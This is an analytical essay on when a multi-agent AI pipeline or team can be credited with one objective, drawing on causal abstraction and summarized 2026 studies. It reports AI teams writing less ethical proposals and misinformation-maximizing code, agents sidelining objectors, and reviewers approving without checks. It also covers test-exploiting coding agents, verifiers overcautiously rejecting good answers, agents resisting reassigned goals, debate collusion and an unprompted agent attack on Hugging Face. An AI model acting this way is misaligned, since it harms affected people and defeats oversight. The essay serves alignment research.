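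In one example, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system can see whether the worker has a degree but not the worker's temperament. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

Hammond and colleagues pair every variable with a second one, its mechanism, which records the rule that sets the first variable's value. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy, and the mechanism of a chance variable is its set of probabilities. Mechanisms can depend on each other. For example, the firm's hiring policy may depend on the share of workers who are hard-working. A rationality relation specifies which policies an agent might adopt, given all the other mechanisms. Under the most common one, best response, an agent adopts a policy with the highest expected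 utility given what everyone else is doing. If each agent makes one decision and all of them best-respond, their policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

The effect of an intervention then depends on whether the agents can adjust to it. Suppose a lottery starts to decide who goes to university. If the firm has already fixed its hiring policy, it will go on treating degrees as before, and Hammond and colleagues call the intervention post-policy. If the firm learns of the lottery before setting its policy, they call the intervention pre-policy. The firm can then work out that a degree is no longer evidence of temperament. When a share p of workers are hard-working, hiring a random worker is worth 5p − 2 on average and rejecting one is worth −p, so the firm should hire everyone if p is above one third.

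### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses pre-policy interventions to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Its example is a mouse on ice, with cheese to its right 90% of the time and to its left otherwise. The mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, so it gets the cheese 70% of the time by heading right and 30% by heading left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start heading left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

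The same kind of experiment can separate ends from means. Suppose someone makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. Changes in the ice then stop affecting its choice, which shows that the mouse cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to a new environment but the finished policy generally doesn't.

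### The actor-critic puzzle

An actor-critic program is a reinforcement learning system with an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward for each available action, unlike the critic in a repair pipeline, which approves work. The actor uses these predictions to choose an action. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues give the actor a utility of Y, the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so the critic does best when its predictions are accurate.

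Neither the actor nor the critic has reward as its objective, yet the program they form seems to pursue reward. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano noticed that a reasonable-looking causal diagram of such a program, with the critic as its only agent, implied that the program had no incentive to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues traced the error to leaving out the actor as a second agent. In their corrected diagram, the critic adapts when actions start to have different effects, but the actor adapts only to the critic. They also drew a coarser diagram with one agent that maximizes reward and called it accurate too. They didn't prove that the coarser diagram was a faithful replacement, a gap that Jørgensen and colleagues fill.

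### Agents and valid abstractions

Their definition of an agent is relative to a utility function U and a rationality relation R. Let c be a context, meaning a setting of every other mechanism in the model, and let F(c) be the policy the component has in that context. R(c) is the set of policies that R allows an agent with utility U to adopt there. The component is an agent relative to R and U if

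F(c) ∈ R(c) for every context c

For best response, R(c) contains the policies that maximize expected U in context c. The condition covers every context, so a component can't qualify just because its policy happens to be best in the current one.

Since a constant utility function still makes everything an agent, Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent, which must also have at least two contexts, c and c′, where

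P_c(S | Pa(S)) ≠ P_c′(S | Pa(S))

Here S is the component's decision and Pa(S) is the information it has when it decides. A non-trivial agent responds differently to the same information when the rest of the system works differently.

To replace a detailed model with a simple one, an observer needs two translations. The first, τ, converts values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones. The second, ω, converts interventions on the detailed mechanisms into interventions on the simple ones. The simple model is a valid abstraction if

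P(τ(V) | y) = P(V* | ω(y)) for every permitted intervention y

where V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the simple ones. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes the requirement as two routes that must lead to the same result: intervene and then simplify, or simplify and then intervene. Making no change counts as a permitted intervention, so the models also have to agree about ordinary behavior. If the system has several equilibria, they have to agree about all of them. The abstraction is strong if every intervention on the simple model also corresponds to one on the detailed model.

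Whether a simpler causal model can replace a detailed one depends on which interventions are permitted. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern replace an object's velocity, height and mass with a description of its energy. This works only if nobody intervenes on the mass directly. Another of their examples, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) repeats, replaces individual voters with three groups. Changing one person's vote then only partly determines what happens to the group. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that every nontrivial abstraction leaves some interventions on the detailed model without a counterpart in the simpler one.

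### The puzzle with numbers

Suppose an actor-critic program has two actions, and reward comes only in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 with probability 0.7. The critic estimates expected rewards of 0.2 and 0.7, and the actor picks action 1. A single agent that maximized reward would do the same. The table shows the effect of each of three separate changes to this setup.

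| Change | Critic reports | Actor picks | A reward maximizer picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 and 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 0 now reaches state 1 with probability 0.8, and the critic relearns | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward now comes only in state 0, and the critic relearns | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 0 now reaches state 1 with probability 0.8, but the critic is frozen | 0.2 and 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

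Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the agreement in the first three rows is general. If s₀ and s₁ are the chances that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and r₀ and r₁ are the chances of a reward in each state, the actor picks action 1 exactly when

s₀r₁ + (1 − s₀)r₀ ≤ s₁r₁ + (1 − s₁)r₀

The two sides are the expected rewards of the two actions, so the actor always picks an action that maximizes reward. The one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-agent model. This is an example of an objective that belongs to a whole system and to neither of its parts.

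The last row is consistent with the theorem because the simple model has variables for the action, the state and the reward but none for the critic, so freezing the critic isn't a permitted intervention. The one-agent description is therefore safe for someone who expects the environment to change while the critic keeps learning, but it would mislead someone who trained the program, stopped the training and then moved it to a new environment. There the program would keep choosing action 1 for an average reward of 0.7 when 0.8 was available.

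Even a critic that keeps learning may not learn that action 0 has improved. The model assumes an equilibrium in which the critic's reports are correct for both actions. But a critic that learns only from the results of chosen actions gets no new evidence about action 0 while the actor keeps choosing action 1. The actor would have to try action 0 from time to time, and until the critic had learned from enough of those trials, the program would behave as in the last row. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe where learning settles and not how it gets there, and that some groups of learning programs cycle between strategies without settling.

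### Why a shared goal may not be enough

The result also depends on how the parts respond to each other. In a pipeline version of an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, a planner and an executor share a utility function, and each chooses between an old and a new file format. Their shared utility is 2 if both choose the new format, 1 if both choose the old one, and 0 if their choices differ.

Under best response, there are two stable outcomes, one where both components use the old format and one where both use the new one. In the first, neither component can gain by switching alone, so they may stay with the old format. A single agent choosing both formats would always pick the new one. The two models have different sets of equilibria, so the single agent is not a valid replacement, even though the components have exactly the same goal.

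The verdict changes if each agent chooses as if the others will respond to its choice, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality. The planner would pick the new format expecting the executor to follow, the executor would reason the same way, and the pair would act as one agent. By contrast, the method in *Discovering Agents* can merge agents merely because they share a utility function. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a game in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly, the method assigns all the decisions to one agent, which they regard as a mistake.

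First-mover rationality can make a group act less like a single agent, as it would in the actor-critic program. When the reward is either 0 or 1, the average squared error of the best possible prediction is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for action 1 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for action 0. A critic that anticipated the actor's response could therefore lower its error by reporting 0.2 for action 0 and 0 for action 1. The actor would then pick action 0, and the program would earn less reward. This problem is probably uncommon, because ordinary training only fits the critic's predictions to observed rewards. But a critic built from a language model can reason about what its comments will lead a planner to do, so an observer can't assume that it responds as the simpler model requires.

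### Models with fixed weights

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out collective agency in some systems. Suppose a simple model is a strong abstraction of a detailed one, and one of its decisions stands for the decisions of several components. That decision does not belong to a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- **Independent mechanisms.** Each component's policy stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
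- **No merging of inputs.** Whenever the information behind the decision differs in the detailed model, it also differs in the simple one.

If no component changes its policy, the components respond to any given information in the same way in every context. The simple model keeps all the distinctions in that information, so its single decision also responds in the same way in every context. The decision therefore doesn't qualify as a non-trivial agent, which would have to respond differently in at least two contexts.

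Language models in a pipeline usually have fixed weights, and changing a test suite doesn't alter them. If the standing prompts also stay the same, each component's policy is independent of everything else. At first sight, this suggests that no such pipeline can be a non-trivial collective agent.

But the proof needs a requirement missing from the two conditions: the simple model must include everything the components read from outside the group. In the actor-critic program, suppose the actor follows a fixed rule, "read the critic's report and pick the action with the higher number", and the simple model leaves out the critic. When the critic relearns, the actor's choice changes even though its rule doesn't. Nothing the actor reads in the simple model accounts for this change, so the actor looks like a non-trivial agent that responds to reward.

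A repair pipeline can be in the same position. Suppose an engineer rewrites the test for the invoicing bug so that only the change to the rounding rule passes. The planner first proposes correcting the loop, the critic runs the test and sends the work back, and the planner then proposes the rounding change, which the critic approves. The weights and prompts have not changed. If the simple model includes the test results and comments as inputs to each round, the pipeline has applied the same policy to new information, and the proposition applies. If the simple model's only input is the bug report, the pipeline now responds differently to the same input, and the proposition does not cover this case.

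Keeping all the inputs distinct also makes a model complicated when the inputs are text. A simple model might record only that a test failed, while the planner reads the full error message. Suppose the planner proposes a code change after 90% of failures caused by a wrong total and 10% of failures caused by a full disk. If wrong totals cause all the failures at first, and full disks later cause half of them, the planner's rate of proposing code changes after "the test failed" drops from 90% to 50%. The planner would seem to have changed its policy, although it responds to each message as before. To avoid this, the model would have to keep the whole text of every message, and it would then hardly be simpler than the pipeline.

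The underlying difficulty is deciding what counts as a mechanism and what as an input. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the method in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in the mouse example if the model labels some variables as mechanisms, but finds none in essentially the same model without those labels. Their own measure, MEG, doesn't need the distinction. In the comments on an online summary, also titled *Discovering Agents*, one reader objected that a system capable of explicit planning can change its policy in response to a single event. One of the researchers replied to another reader that repetition provides a natural division. What stays fixed over many rounds of a game is a mechanism, and what varies from round to round is an ordinary variable.

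On that division, the test suite is a mechanism and each test result is an ordinary variable. When the suite changes, the pipeline's releases adapt, even though its weights stay fixed. This seems the more useful model for predicting repairs from bug reports. It also limits how much reassurance the proposition can offer. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like theirs could help to rule out collusion in AI debate, a safety method in which models argue against each other and which may fail if they pursue a common goal. Fixed weights would not be enough to rule out collusion, because the debaters read each other's arguments.

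### Countries as single agents

To test their approach on a larger group, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much pollution to produce. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The detailed model finds an equilibrium among all the citizens. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ².

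The interventions reduced citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 new ones. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels that occur without any intervention. The table gives the average absolute error, summed over the five countries.

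| Voting rule | One agent per country | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under VCG, citizens report their preferences, and payments between them make truthful reporting each citizen's best strategy. The country then chooses the pollution level that maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities. That sum has the same form as the country's utility function, with A, B and D equal to the totals of a, b and d, so the one-agent model is exact, much as in Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect translation.

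Median voting has no such formula. Jørgensen and colleagues started every country at zero pollution and repeatedly moved each one toward its median citizen's preferred level until the numbers stopped changing. The low error in the table suggests that each country still behaves much like one agent, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. In equilibrium, a country in the simple model produces

q = α/2 − δQ, where α = A/B and δ = D/B

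Setting α to 2(q + δQ) reproduces any pollution levels exactly, whatever the value of δ. The network produced a new α for each country after each intervention, so it could fit any voting rule whose results it could learn to predict. It also received the changes to all 1,000 citizens, so one country's inferred preferences could depend on what happened to citizens of another. Earlier work such as *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) restricts how a model may translate interventions, but Jørgensen and colleagues leave most such restrictions to the user. A stricter test would compute each country's α from its own citizens only and then check how the country responds to changes abroad.

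Under the third rule, each country picks a citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences. After the draw, the country behaves exactly like one agent, but the next draw may pick a citizen with very different preferences. Leaving aside the harm from total pollution, one citizen's preferred level can be more than three times another's, given the ranges in the simulation. The network was given the interventions but not the draws, so its predictions could not account for which citizen had been picked. The baseline error is about 1.25 under the other rules and 4.645 under this one, which shows how much the draws matter.

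An observer could describe such a country as an agent whose preferences change at random, but this would describe the lottery more than any aim the country has. A pipeline that assigned each task to a random reviewer would have the same problem if the reviewers had different standards. If the log showed which reviewer had a given task, an engineer could still describe the pipeline as one agent for that task.

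### What a test on a language-model system would need

Jørgensen and colleagues discuss systems of language models but don't report experiments on them. The citizens they simulate have known utility functions, and a computer can find the equilibrium. For the components of a pipeline, neither the utility functions nor the equilibrium is given. A fixed pipeline may not be in equilibrium, since its planner can't learn how a new critic behaves unless the comments or the stored history reveal it.

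An engineer could still test a one-agent description directly by listing the interventions it should cover, making each one on the real pipeline, and comparing the results with the description's predictions. Exact agreement is unlikely, so the engineer would also need a measure of error. Jørgensen and colleagues averaged the error over a fixed distribution of interventions in their simulation, but they think the right measure depends on the application.

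A low average error can hide the most important failures. Suppose an engineer tests "it seeks working software" on the repair pipeline with 100 interventions. In 99 of them, she changes the type of bug, and the predicted share of working repairs is wrong by 1 percentage point. In the remaining one, she installs the critic with the opposite standard, and the prediction is wrong by 94 points. The average error is still under 2 points. Someone who plans to let customers supply their own critics would need to report that intervention separately.

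## Whether an attributed objective holds in new situations

An attributed objective has to hold under the changes that might occur after someone starts relying on it. A pipeline can receive a new kind of input, such as an unfamiliar bug, or run in a changed environment, such as one where the test suite contains a mistake. An engineer can also replace or remove one of its components. The table compares predictions about the repair pipeline based on W, the objective that the software works, with predictions based on a description of the pipeline's components.

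| What changes | Prediction from W | Prediction from the parts |
|---|---|---|
| New input: an unfamiliar kind of bug | A repair that works, if the pipeline can find one | Very little until someone measures the planner on such bugs |
| Changed environment: the test is wrong | A repair that works, even though it fails the test | A repair that passes the test, because the critic goes by the test |
| Replaced component: a new critic | The same choices, perhaps made less well | Releases that follow the new critic's standard |
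| Removed component: no critic | Another component starts checking the work | Unchecked work, unless another component's prompt asks for checks |

The attributed objective is most useful for new inputs, where no one has yet observed how the parts behave. For the other changes, it implies something stronger, that the system will compensate. Someone who wants to finish an essay and breaks their right hand will type with the left. A pipeline will do something similar only if some component receives information about the change and is built or trained to respond to it. The actor-critic program with a frozen critic, for example, kept choosing the worse action after the environment changed.

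### A faulty test and a lenient critic

An engineer could check these predictions with an experiment in which each bug report comes with two possible changes, and the critic comments in favor of one before the planner and executor submit anything. The critic counts as part of the environment, so the planner and executor can win or lose its approval.

On 100 ordinary tasks, the change that works also passes the tests and has the critic's approval. The system submits it 90 times. The objectives W, T (the tests pass) and C (the critic approves) all favor that change. An observer who assumes that the system takes the favored action 90% of the time therefore gives all three the same log-likelihood, 90 ln 0.9 + 10 ln 0.1, or about −32.5.

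The engineer then prepares 20 tasks with a faulty test, which passes the change that leaves the software broken and fails the one that works. The system submits the test-passing change 16 times. At the fitted rate of 90%, the log-likelihoods are

T: 16 ln 0.9 + 4 ln 0.1 ≈ −10.9

W: 4 ln 0.9 + 16 ln 0.1 ≈ −37.3

The odds favor T by about 280 billion to one. W scores much worse than a coin toss, which would score −13.9. The fall from 90% to 80% is only weak evidence against T, because a system that really took the test-passing change 90% of the time would do so 16 times or fewer in about 13% of such batches.

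C scores the same as T because this critic bases its approval on the test. To separate them, the engineer swaps in a lenient critic that approves every change without comment, and prepares 20 more tasks with faulty tests. T still predicts about 18 test-passing changes, and W predicts about two. C no longer favors either change, since the critic would approve both. Suppose the system submits the test-passing change on eight of the 20 tasks.

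| Tasks | Test-passing changes | W | T | C | The parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary | 90 | −32.5 | −32.5 | −32.5 | −32.5 |
| 20 with a faulty test | 16 | −37.3 | −10.9 | −10.9 | −10.0 |
| 20 with a faulty test and a lenient critic | 8 | −19.7 | −28.5 | −13.9 | −13.5 |

T predicted the faulty tests well and then failed when the critic changed. C survived, but only by turning into a coin toss.

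The last column follows from two facts about the planner. Without comments, it picks the working change 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1), and a comment multiplies the odds of the favored change by six. On ordinary tasks, the comment favors the working change, so the odds of that change are 1.5 × 6, or 9 to 1. When a test is faulty, the comment favors the test-passing change, so the odds of that change are 6/1.5, or 4 to 1. Without comments, the system submits the test-passing change 40% of the time.

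This comparison makes describing the system by its parts look more accurate than it would be in practice, because the example is invented, including both the planner's numbers and the results. A real engineer would have to measure the planner's numbers, and the log of ordinary tasks wouldn't be enough. A planner that was right 90% of the time and ignored all comments would have produced the same log, but would have submitted the working change on most of the faulty-test tasks. Even when describing the system by its parts, the engineer would need to intervene by running the planner without comments to tell the two planners apart.

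Researchers have run tests of this kind on coding agents. According to *SpecGuard* (2026), the benchmark ImpossibleBench alters tests so that they contradict the task description and measures whether agents exploit them. *SpecBench* (2026) compares an agent's pass rate on tests of individual features with its pass rate on held-out tests that combine those features. T predicts a large gap, but an agent that wanted working software and lacked the skill to make the features work together would show the same gap. The altered tests therefore separate T from W better.

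### The same model alone and in a team

Judging a system by testing the model that fills its roles assumes that the model's values carry over to the system. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by giving 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model.

Ten of the tasks went to a consultancy. The researchers based them on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so each client wanted something that a real company had pursued by allegedly illegal means. One client, a regional bank, wanted higher profit margins. In the team version, managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the roles and simulated the discussion before writing its own proposal.

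A software team did the other two tasks, with a project manager dividing the work among coders who approved each other's code. One task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles to attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge.

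For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs and measured views, misinformation, cost per patient and missed cases of sepsis. For the consultancy, a language model graded each proposal's business value and ethics, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The table shows the average difference between teams and single agents, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

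| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics in every setting. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets full marks for ethics, but this explains only about a fifth of the ethics gap in the consultancy setting. On the original scale of 1 to 7, single agents led by 2.92 points with refusals included and by 2.27 points (1.59 standard deviations) without them. Human raters who didn't know where the proposals came from also scored 74 of them, giving single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, a difference of 0.87 standard deviations. Their ratings correlated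 only moderately with the language model's (0.57), so the direction of the gap is better established than its size.

The transcripts suggest two causes. First, dividing up a task narrowed what each agent thought about. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned to financial projections or web searches did their work without considering them. Second, teams on the news task mostly left out the hard-coded safeguards, such as a filter for sensational keywords, that single agents usually combined with a language model's predictions.

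The other cause was that agents failed to correct each other. When consultants objected, colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, a coder devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a second coder to approve it. The second coder did so despite having written a more balanced algorithm. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own code.

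These results show that the system's values can't be inferred from its components' values. Every member of the team was a copy of a model that, working alone, gave more weight to ethics than the team did. A copy told to make financial projections is arguably a different component from a copy told to write the whole proposal, and its values in that role may be the ones that count. But that is only part of the explanation, because some copies objected in their assigned roles and the proposals went ahead regardless. An observer who knew what every component would say about a proposal still couldn't predict the proposal without also knowing whose objections could stop it.

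The ethics gap between single agents and teams varied with the model and the task, so it doesn't show that the team has a stable objective of its own, such as profit. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings. In the third, a news task, single agents and teams both became more cautious by the same amount, so the gap stayed. Shen and colleagues found no clear general gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, and teams of GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

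The transcripts could also have come from a team that lost an ethical rule while dividing up the work and wasn't working against it. Such a team would follow the rule once someone put it back, whereas a team pursuing profit would look for ways around it. The agents excluded objectors, which looks a little like working around a rule, but they would also have done this if they wrote only to whoever was contributing to their part of the job.

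Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, repeated the two software tasks with a project manager and eight coders. They told both teams and single agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because catching that many cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, which alone brings the average to at least $1,080.

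With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Only the input had changed, but an observer who concluded from the sepsis task that Mythos Preview teams put savings far ahead of safety would have wrongly expected a large gap on the news task.

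Srinivasan and colleagues also had a language model read the sepsis transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these three behaviors. This fits diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. The evidence is weaker because the model that read the transcripts could see how each run had ended, though it had to support its judgments with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

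### Integration without an objective

The members of a team like this might seem too loosely connected for the team to have an objective. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) developed tests for whether a group of language models is more than a collection of individuals. In the experiments, each of ten agents proposes a whole number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target.

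One of the tests calculates

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess in that round, measured against an equal share of the target. A positive S means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. Information that several parts provide only in combination is called synergy.

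Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions: plain instructions, a persona for every agent, and personas plus an instruction to think about what other agents might do. After correction for bias, S was typically above zero in all three. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, so the finding applies to the groups taken together and is little evidence about any one of them. A further test measured how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error. The result was above zero only for the groups told to think about others. These groups were more tightly coordinated, but they didn't solve the game significantly more often.

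Riedl also gave the agents their aim. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) points out that Riedl instructed them to help the group reach a target and measured their coordination. The group's distance from that target served as V. The tests can show how the agents' behavior fits together in relation to a supplied aim, but they can't be used to find the aim.

A system can be integrated without having an objective, or have an objective with very little integration. Suppose two components each flip a coin, and an alarm sounds if the coins differ. Neither coin alone carries any information about the alarm, but together they determine it, so all the information is synergy. Nobody would say that the pair is trying to do anything. Five identical thermostats in one room have almost no synergy, because any one of them carries nearly the same information as the rest.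 Yet it is as reasonable to ascribe the objective of keeping the room at 20 degrees to all five as to a single thermostat.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that anyone who calls a system more than the sum of its parts should show synergy about an outcome relevant to the task. They accept that their theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which outcome to use or how far ahead to predict. Those choices are similar to the commitments that Abel and colleagues thought an observer must make when judging agency.

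Their account of fragility is more useful for predicting what happens after a change. Redundant information can survive the loss of one part because other parts also carry it, while synergy can vanish when a single part fails. If a pipeline's components may change, it is therefore risky to predict its behavior from an objective that depends on a precise interplay between them, and safer to predict it from an aim that every component has separately. Some division of labor still helps, since neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success in Riedl's groups, but the combination did.

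### Replacing and removing components

*Agents that Matter* (2026) compares removing agents from several kinds of team with switching them to a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. Removing an agent reduced success in 91% of cases, and the losses were especially large for coders and for orchestrators, the agents that direct the others. Switching an agent's model typically changed success by about one percentage point, and 46% of the switches helped.

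The removals count against the idea that a team will compensate for a missing member, at least with the designs tested. The replacements are harder to interpret, because the teams may have had objectives that survived a change of model, or the new model may simply have followed the same role instructions. *ExRole* (2026) supports the second explanation for a question-answering team. Adding an agent's role to predictions that already used its identity and the stage reduced error by about 19%, and actions varied far more when the same agent changed roles than when different agents filled the same role.

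An agent's role can depend on a single sentence in its prompt. In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), a planner, an executor and a reviewer worked on mathematics problems. When the researchers deleted the role clauses from the prompts and asked every agent for its current answer, all three gave their own final answers. Only the planner's behavior changed, because one sentence in its prompt had prohibited it from answering. Someone who attributed a cooperative plan to this team would therefore have been describing the effect of that sentence.

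The effect of one replacement may also be a poor predictor of the effect of the next. Jiang and colleagues found that on a software benchmark, upgrading the executor made almost no difference in teams of open-weight models but added 22.6 percentage points in teams of stronger commercial ones. Teams that must coordinate without fixed roles may be even more sensitive to replacements. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* cites work by Hayler and colleagues in which frontier agents coordinated well with copies of themselves and poorly with other models. A team built from one model could therefore look like a single agent until someone replaced a member with a different model.

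### What keeps an aim in place

Information about the system's aim has to reach the components and change what they do. Srinivasan and colleagues gave every coder a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements for the whole system. The document helped modestly and unreliably, and it didn't make coders more likely to test the finished program. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Together, the two measures raised the sepsis teams to the level of single agents for all five models. On the news task, they brought the teams to within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6.

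This result is also evidence against a stable profit objective, because an agent intent on saving money might have worked around the safety lead, and the teams didn't. Still, a team with a safety lead is a different system, so an observer shouldn't use its good behavior to predict what the original team would do.

Correcting errors can make a system's result independent of the steps it took to get there, which is why the repair pipeline's releases stay good when its planner gets worse. But correction holds the system to the corrector's standard, even if that standard is wrong. In the faulty-test experiment, the critic's comments steered the planner away from repairs that worked. Reviews by other agents also failed to close the gap reliably in the sepsis and news teams, even when the prompts told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

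A corrector can also do harm by pursuing its own role too hard. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe verifiers that keep rejecting good answers because they accept only answers that are beyond doubt. They added a steering agent to a search pipeline with five roles. This agent reads the overall goal and the messages between components, and can attach advice or send work back. An untrained steering agent that intervened at every handoff lowered the average score by 7.14 points and more than doubled the number of turns. After training on whole-task outcomes, the steering agent raised the score by 5.34 points.

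In a version with a single search agent, the researchers trained the steering agent with one model and then used it with three others, and scores rose by 5.92 to 15.78 points. The component that tracked the goal stayed the same while the one doing the work changed. This seems a good arrangement for an objective that has to persist when other components are replaced.

Correction can make a system's final output more honest than its first drafts. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes a writing pipeline in which one component drafts, another checks the draft against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The checker classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. When given a literature review that it could complete only by inventing material, the pipeline moved over five rounds from attempting fabrication to refusing and proposing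 alternatives, although it was never prompted to refuse. This is one case from a working system, without a controlled comparison, and the pipeline wrote the paper about itself under Waites's direction. Unlike the reviewers in the software teams, its checker had the advantage of evidence to test the draft against.

A long task also requires some memory of the aim. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways of losing it. In commitment drift, the aim is missing from what the model later reads, as would happen if a repair pipeline dropped the user's request from its prompts. In binding drift, the aim is still there, but the model no longer connects it to the right thing. For example, the pipeline might keep "fix the total" in every prompt but start working on the wrong total, and repeating the request more often might not help.

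An agent can also pick up the wrong objective from stored history. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximize a fund's profits in a simulation where other messages urged them to reduce emissions. The newer models they tested kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted toward reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A component that passes every test with a clean history may therefore behave differently when it replaces another one halfway through a task.

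Habits carry over in the same way. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through series of shopping, travel and search tasks. A small model that inherited a larger model's history on the shopping tasks copied its detailed search queries and completed about 35 percentage points more of the remaining work. Strong models that inherited a weak model's history did worse. Replacing the full history with a summary reduced both effects, so shortening the history to keep out bad habits may also remove good ones. Averaged over the three kinds of task, the summary raised the larger model's score after taking over from the smaller one from 23.7% to 29.9%, and lowered the smaller model's score after taking over from the larger one from 28.6% to 14.7%.

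Memory also makes an assigned objective harder to change. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their standing instructions to make minimizing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. For the agents that failed to switch, past behavior would have been a better predictor of their trades than their current instructions.

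## The motive attributed to about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it or to work together. Several observers later ascribed a common aim to the agents but disagreed about what it was.

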